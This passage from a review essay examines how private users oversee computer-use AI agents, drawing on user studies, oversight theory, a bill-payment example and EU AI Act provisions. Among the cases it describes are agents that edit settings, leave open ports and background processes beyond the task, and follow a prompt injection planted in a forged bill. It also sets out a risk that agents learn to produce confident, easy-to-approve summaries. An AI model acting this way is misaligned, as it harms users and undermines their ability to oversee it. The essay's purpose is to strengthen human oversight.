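Twelve people who had not taken part in the interviews tested AgentTrace on three scenarios. In one, an agent asked to get a Python project running also edited the user's command-line settings. In another, the agent installed a skill that brought in extra software. In the third, it completed a job but opened a network port and left a background process running. Participants examined each scenario with both AgentTrace and a more conventional screen that had a chat-style summary and a simplified log.

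| | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the recovery plan (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With the summary and log, people usually understood that the task had succeeded but missed side effects such as an open port. Their cleanup plans were often vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named specific settings, packages and scheduled jobs to inspect or undo.

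The size of the improvement is uncertain because every participant saw every scenario on both screens. Peng and Li varied the order, but by the second viewing people had already seen the same actions and thought about the same kinds of questions. People who started with the summary got a second chance with AgentTrace, which would make AgentTrace look better, while those who started with AgentTrace could remember what they had learned from it, which would make the summary look better. These effects may not cancel out. AgentTrace was also a mock-up with prepared information, so the test doesn't show how well people would do if the software failed to record a change.

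The results from AgentTrace and Magentic-UI probably differ mainly because participants had to answer different questions. Peng and Li asked AgentTrace participants, for example, whether the agent had modified configuration files or left anything behind. These participants knew what fault to look for and only had to find and read the answer in one of AgentTrace's views. Participants in the Magentic-UI study had to decide whether an answer was correct, so they had to work out what might be wrong with it.

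The trace may not contain the answer to that harder question. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price, and only two people noticed. A trace is good evidence of which pages the agent opened, but it reveals little about what the agent would have found on others. One participant in the third study trusted the agent to have searched thoroughly, but said, "I can't really check that."

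Other differences favoured AgentTrace. Peng and Li compared it with a simplified log, whereas the ordinary Magentic-UI trace already included every step and many screenshots, which left less room for improvement. People checking Magentic-UI's answers could also open the websites and do the task themselves, whichever trace they had. The difference in questions doesn't fully explain the different results, because AgentTrace's users also picked out more risky actions without being told which ones to look for. But AgentTrace's timeline can highlight actions such as opening a port, so participants may not have had to think of these risks on their own.

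Tests of two other designs also suggest that checking is easier to speed up than to make more accurate. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, which reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people checked and corrected agents' answers, and they ended up with the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with an ordinary list of links, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they were right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that human reviewers considered relevant, so users who look only at what it highlights will sometimes miss important evidence.

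*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain in accuracy. The system turns a finished run into a diagram of connected steps, and the user can click on each step to see its input and output. Twenty regular users of agents understood runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Every run they reviewed contained an error, so the result doesn't show whether the diagram also made people suspicious of correct work. In two of the five review tasks, the mistake was in the request, which left out or misstated something the user needed. An agent can carry out a request like that perfectly, and the user will find the mistake only by comparing the diagram with what they wanted.

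### Watching the agent work

Someone who watches an agent live may be able to stop a mistake before it needs repair. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites designed to manipulate their visitors. One site had a pre-checked box allowing it to share personal information, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on such sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. To supervise, they watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, or skip the rest of a task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

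Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time on average when working alone and 85% when supervising. They did better when supervising on ten designs, worse on two and the same on four, which everyone avoided either way. The largest improvement was for the pre-checked box, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

Operator itself may account for much of the improvement. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. For those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Pausing at the right moment therefore seems to help, but supervisors still often approved what the website wanted. They also avoided some manipulations by ending the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through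 the terms and conditions. Tang and colleagues counted this as success, but the user would not have got the purchase or subscription they wanted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from supervisors being more cautious rather than better at spotting manipulation.

Supervisors were slightly less likely to notice that a website was manipulative. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Interviews showed that several people had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent chose, which may explain the difference. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the trash bags that Operator had picked, then went back to the website and decided that they might be too small. Watching an agent's every move can draw attention away from the options it passed over, and a finished trace may not show those options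 either.

The screen made supervision harder. It showed the agent's written plan beside a view of the browser, and eight people described switching between the two, often missing actions because the browser changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. While they worked out whether it had picked the cheapest product, they had less attention for the website. A real user would have more at stake than someone watching a recording of fictional purchases, but might also be distracted by other tasks, such as answering email.

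*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes another comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. Pauses and limits can reduce how many problems reach the user, but the user still has to recognize the rest.

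## What a lay supervisor needs to know

A private user needs to understand an agent only well enough to prevent the harm it could do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a useful account of what this requires in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight, and argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective.

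### Four conditions for effective oversight

Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The stop messages Yue sent from her phone were pseudo-options. In some ways a private user has more power than an employee, since they can disconnect an account or uninstall the agent without anyone's permission. But they may be able to do so only from one computer.

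Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. The overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what each intervention would do. Sterz and colleagues take some basics for granted, such as knowing what a stop button is. Users of an agent may lack even this kind of basic knowledge. They may not know whether closing the window, typing "stop" or shutting the laptop will end the run.

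Self-control means the person can decide on an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A private user may supervise an agent while cooking dinner. If the agent runs overnight, nobody is supervising it live, however well informed its owner is.

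A supervisor has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks and give due weight to other people's interests. Most users want to protect their own files and money, but they also want the task done. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who has to check an AI system for unfairness while trying to invite only the best candidates. A personal agent can also harm other people, such as a friend whose private messages it forwards, and the user may be less careful about that.

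Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, anyone who meets the conditions of power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Someone who could not have known what an agent was about to do, or could not have stopped it, is therefore not responsible for failing to stop it. They might still be to blame for connecting the agent to their email without finding out how to stop it. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one.

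These conditions are based on argument rather than experiment, and were meant for high-risk systems, where an organization appoints the overseer. "Sufficient" knowledge is deliberately left vague because it depends on the situation. The details still need to be worked out for a private user supervising an agent.

### Seven questions

The ways people fail to supervise agents suggest what a lay supervisor needs to know. People may not know how to stop a run or what an agent can access. They may also approve a request without seeing what led to it, or accept work because it passed a test that didn't cover the fault.

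The table turns these failures into questions and separates what the software could show from what only the user knows. The software part draws on *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* by Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026). They reviewed agents that operate on-screen interfaces, discussed the results with eight practitioners, and then had 20 people give tasks to a researcher who played the agent. Their catalogue of design features includes showing the next action, the outside resources an agent can use and the risk of a step, and letting the user stop the agent or return to an earlier step. The researchers proposed some of these features themselves, and existing agents don't have them.

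| Question | What the product can supply | What only the user can bring | How to test whether the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | A current list of accounts, files and services, including what it may change in each | Which of them are private or would be hard to lose | Name a file and an account, and ask whether the agent could open or change them |
| What will the next action do? | A plain statement of the effect, such as "permanently deletes 312 emails" | Whether they want that effect | Show a request and ask what will be different afterward |
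| What prompted it? | A link to the user's request, the skill, the email or the web page behind the action | Whether that source should have any say | Show an action that came from a line in an email, and ask where it came from |
| What can be undone? | Which effects are reversible, how and until when | Which losses they could live with | Have the user restore something the agent deleted in a practice run |
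| How do I stop it? | A stop control that works on every device and confirms that the agent has halted | Being available and noticing in time | Start a harmless run and have the user stop it from their phone |
| What would a correct result look like? | The agent's reading of the request and the assumptions it made | The purpose, the exceptions and a sense of what is normal | Before the run, ask for one thing that must happen and one that must not |
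| What does a passed check leave untested? | What the check compared and what it left out | Facts that no file or website contains | Ask for a mistake that the check would miss |

The tests in the last column are suggestions, not an established exam. They require people to do or predict something because people tend to overestimate how much they understand.

### An example: paying the bills

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the household bills that arrived by email this month. It finds three: $94 for electricity, $41 for water and $180 from a plumber. The user has already paid the plumber in cash. According to the water bill, the company has changed its bank account.

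The user first checks what the agent can access. The product lists the whole mailbox, the everyday bank account and a savings account that shares its login. Only the user knows that the savings are for a house deposit, so they disconnect that account before the agent starts.

The agent then asks to pay the water bill. A prompt that showed only the name of the payment tool and the amount would look routine, since the user normally pays $41. A prompt that read "Send $41 to an account you have never paid before" would be much more useful. A link from the new account number to the email would show the user where the change came from. They could then call the company, using the phone number on an old bill, to check whether the email is genuine. If it is forged, the line about the new account is a prompt injection that worked on the agent, but the user can still refuse the payment.

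Next, the user needs to know what they can undo. They can usually cancel a scheduled payment before its date, but the bank may be unable to recover a completed transfer. It is therefore safer to have the agent schedule the payments for the next day. Even if the user stops the agent, payments it has already scheduled will still go out unless the user cancels them with the bank.

The correct payments would total $135, with nothing for the plumber. The agent instead reports that it has checked its work and found three bills, three payments and $315 on both sides. The check is accurate, but it only compares payments with emails, so it can't detect that the user paid one bill in cash, that another is a forgery or that a fourth came by post.

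None of this requires knowing how to program. The software could display everything the user needs to know about the agent. The user would contribute knowledge of the cash payment, a sense of what the bills normally cost and some doubt about the new account number.

### Knowledge of agents and knowledge of the task

The evidence suggests that knowing the task helps people judge whether an agent's work is right more than experience with agents does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill seemed to help people find hidden faults, but experience with agents didn't. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues argue that a doctor with long experience of diagnosing a disease may be quicker to notice when a system misdiagnoses it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people need solid knowledge of a field to step in when automation fails,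 and that experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field.

However, how often people use agents is a poor measure of what they know about a particular one. Yue knew her own inbox but not how to stop OpenClaw, and most of the incidents Yan reconstructed also involved gaps in what developers knew about the product. A user therefore needs specific facts about an agent to keep it under control, and those facts can change with the next update. This research offers little evidence that general lessons about how language models work would help.

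This is fairly good news for lay users, because they are the experts on many household tasks. They know best which emails they want to keep and which bills they have paid. Supervision is harder when they delegate something they couldn't judge themselves, such as a tax return. The product can show which form the agent filled in and where each number came from, but a user who doesn't know the tax rules still can't tell whether the return is correct. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never gain the skill to check it. For work like this, someone who knows the subject would probably help a private user more than a course on agents would.

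### Teach users

One response to the gap is to teach people to supervise agents. Only the user knows what they wanted, so some of the job will always be theirs. What they learn about judging results can also be useful with the next agent they install. Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle strengthen all four of their conditions, for instance by helping people notice when their attention is slipping. They cite a 2008 experiment on process control to support the claim that people who encounter system errors in training can get better at spotting errors later.

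Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people which errors to expect, how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one, and how to recognize their own fatigue. They also recommend that people occasionally do the task without AI. For example, someone who pays the bills by hand every few months would remember what they normally cost.

The second round of Dissanayake and colleagues' study comes close to testing training with agents, since participants repaired more hidden faults after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. But everyone completed both rounds in the same session, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

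Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep up the skills they learn, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Their evidence includes developers who say they struggle to stay engaged, and a study that measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent, and much of their other evidence concerns older forms of automation or chatbots. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether, or how quickly, a person who uses an agent at home would lose the ability to supervise it.

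They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize and track while it runs. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder to learn than searching, but not to think that people can't learn it.

The practical problems with teaching seem more serious. Nobody is in charge of training private users, phishing lessons at work reduced clicks only slightly, and facts about a product go out of date. Training would therefore probably work best inside the product, as a few minutes of practice when the user first connects an account. The user could stop a harmless run from their phone, restore a deleted file and look for a mistake in sample bills. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that employers could plant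 known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A trial of such training should include correct work as well as faults, and test people again some weeks later.

### Redesign the product

Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to do almost all the oversight, although products give them hardly any means to do it. This is a strong argument for changing the products. The software already has, or could work out, the answers to many of the questions in the table, so it makes little sense to expect millions of people to memorize them. A self-updating list of connected accounts also stays correct when the settings change, unlike something the user learned on the first day.

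Besides showing facts, a product can prompt people to think. Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- The user records their own answer before seeing the agent's.
- At an important moment, the product asks what assumption an approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that the user can compare them.
- The agent can't take a consequential step until the user has verified something specific.

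Recording an answer first would work well for the household bills. A user who wrote down that they expected to pay about $135 would see at once that $315 was wrong. They would not have to suspect the plumber's bill in particular, and writing the estimate down would take only a few seconds.

The main objection is that a better display may make people more confident without making them more accurate, as happened with the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are not enough, because explanations can be wrong and a user who reads the agent's explanation first may find it harder to think of another. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, which gives companies a reason not to build such systems.

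A company's incentives could make supervision harder. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may end up producing confident summaries that are easy to approve. A tired user's approvals would then help make the next version harder to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

Many of their other remedies depend on an employer, such as enforcing breaks, rotating the job between people, and ensuring that the person who checks the work doesn't benefit from approving it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which extends Sterz and colleagues' conditions with research on work design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could give overseers better intentions. That also assumes that oversight is someone's job. At home, one person gives the agent its task, benefits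 from the result and checks it, usually in their spare time.

Redesign is therefore most promising for factual questions about the software, such as what the agent can access or how to stop it. AgentTrace helped people with such questions. Whether the result is right often depends on something outside the software, and in those cases the best a product can do is get the user to say what they expect.

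### Take the decision away from users

A limit that the program enforces protects users even if they don't know about it or aren't paying attention at the critical moment. Google's redesigned browser warning got many more people to choose safely but did little to improve their understanding, and an agent's defaults could go further by removing some choices. For example, an agent could pay bills only from a separate account that holds $200, wait a day before paying anyone new, and move deleted emails to a trash folder that it can't empty.

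If people are responsible only for what they can know about and influence, it is also fairer for the company that chooses an agent's defaults to answer for much of what the agent does under them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can work badly when those users have little practical control. Making the company answerable would also give it a reason to choose safer defaults.

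But limits can't catch a mistake that stays within them. If the user has paid the plumber by transfer before, the second payment of $180 goes through because the recipient is known and the account holds enough money. Limits also get in the way of legitimate tasks. A one-day wait holds up the deposit a new plumber wants when the boiler has broken, and a user who often runs into such delays may switch the limit off.

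It can also be hard to decide which company is responsible for the harm. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the company that makes the model can't foresee every risk that arises when others combine it with particular tools and settings. A wrong payment might result from a combination of the model, a skill, the connection to the bank and a setting that the user changed. Such combinations make it harder to assign blame for a particular loss, but they are a weak defence of an unsafe default, because it is usually clear who chose the default.

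Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who go further and expect better models to make human oversight obsolete. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them. For example, even a perfectly obedient agent paying the household bills couldn't know about the cash payment unless the user mentioned it. But a very good agent might ask whether the user had already paid any of the bills, so the user wouldn't have to think of it.

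Enforced limits are the best protection against irreparable losses because they work even when the user is asleep or mistaken. They protect much less against small errors that only the user could recognize. Catching those requires both a product that shows the relevant facts and a user who has thought about what to expect, and most of the teaching should probably go into helping users form those expectations.

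### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight but largely leaves out private users. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

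These requirements cover several of the seven questions, including how to stop the system. But Sterz and colleagues observe that the article's list of what overseers must be able to do omits the system's input. This is a serious gap for an agent, because a line in an incoming email can cause it to make a payment. The list also does not require the overseer to know what a correct result would look like.

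Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 fits agents badly because it assumes people can follow what the system is doing as it happens and can halt or reverse it. The article requires the stop procedure to bring the system to "a halt in a safe state", but an agent that has already sent a payment may have no safe state to return to.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations and people who use a high-risk system under their own authority, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This roughly matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions of knowledge and power. Gardhouse and colleagues find the duty weak in practice. Providers must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, but in their reading the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out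 the specified measures.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes, such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller companies in particular. An employer could probably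 comply by offering a suitable course, without checking whether anyone who took it can stop an agent.

The AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up version of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The awareness part is close to general risk awareness. Informed deployment could include operational understanding, but the definition doesn't specify what someone would have to know.

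People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the Act and have none of a deployer's duties. The Act doesn't require anyone to train them either, because Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI on behalf of a provider or deployer. A shop owner who has an employee pay the shop's invoices with an agent must support that employee's AI literacy, but has no such duty when the employee uses the same agent to pay bills at home.

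Private users could benefit from Article 14 if their agent counts as high-risk, since the provider would have to design it for effective oversight. It is uncertain whether a general-purpose assistant counts. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system would be high-risk unless the provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials suggested such uses were feasible. A provider that properly excluded these uses could keep a household assistant outside Article 14. The Act also exempts most open-source systems that are not high-risk, which may include OpenClaw. Consumer protection and product safety law still applies to products outside these rules, but Article 14 doesn't require their makers to provide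 even a working stop button.
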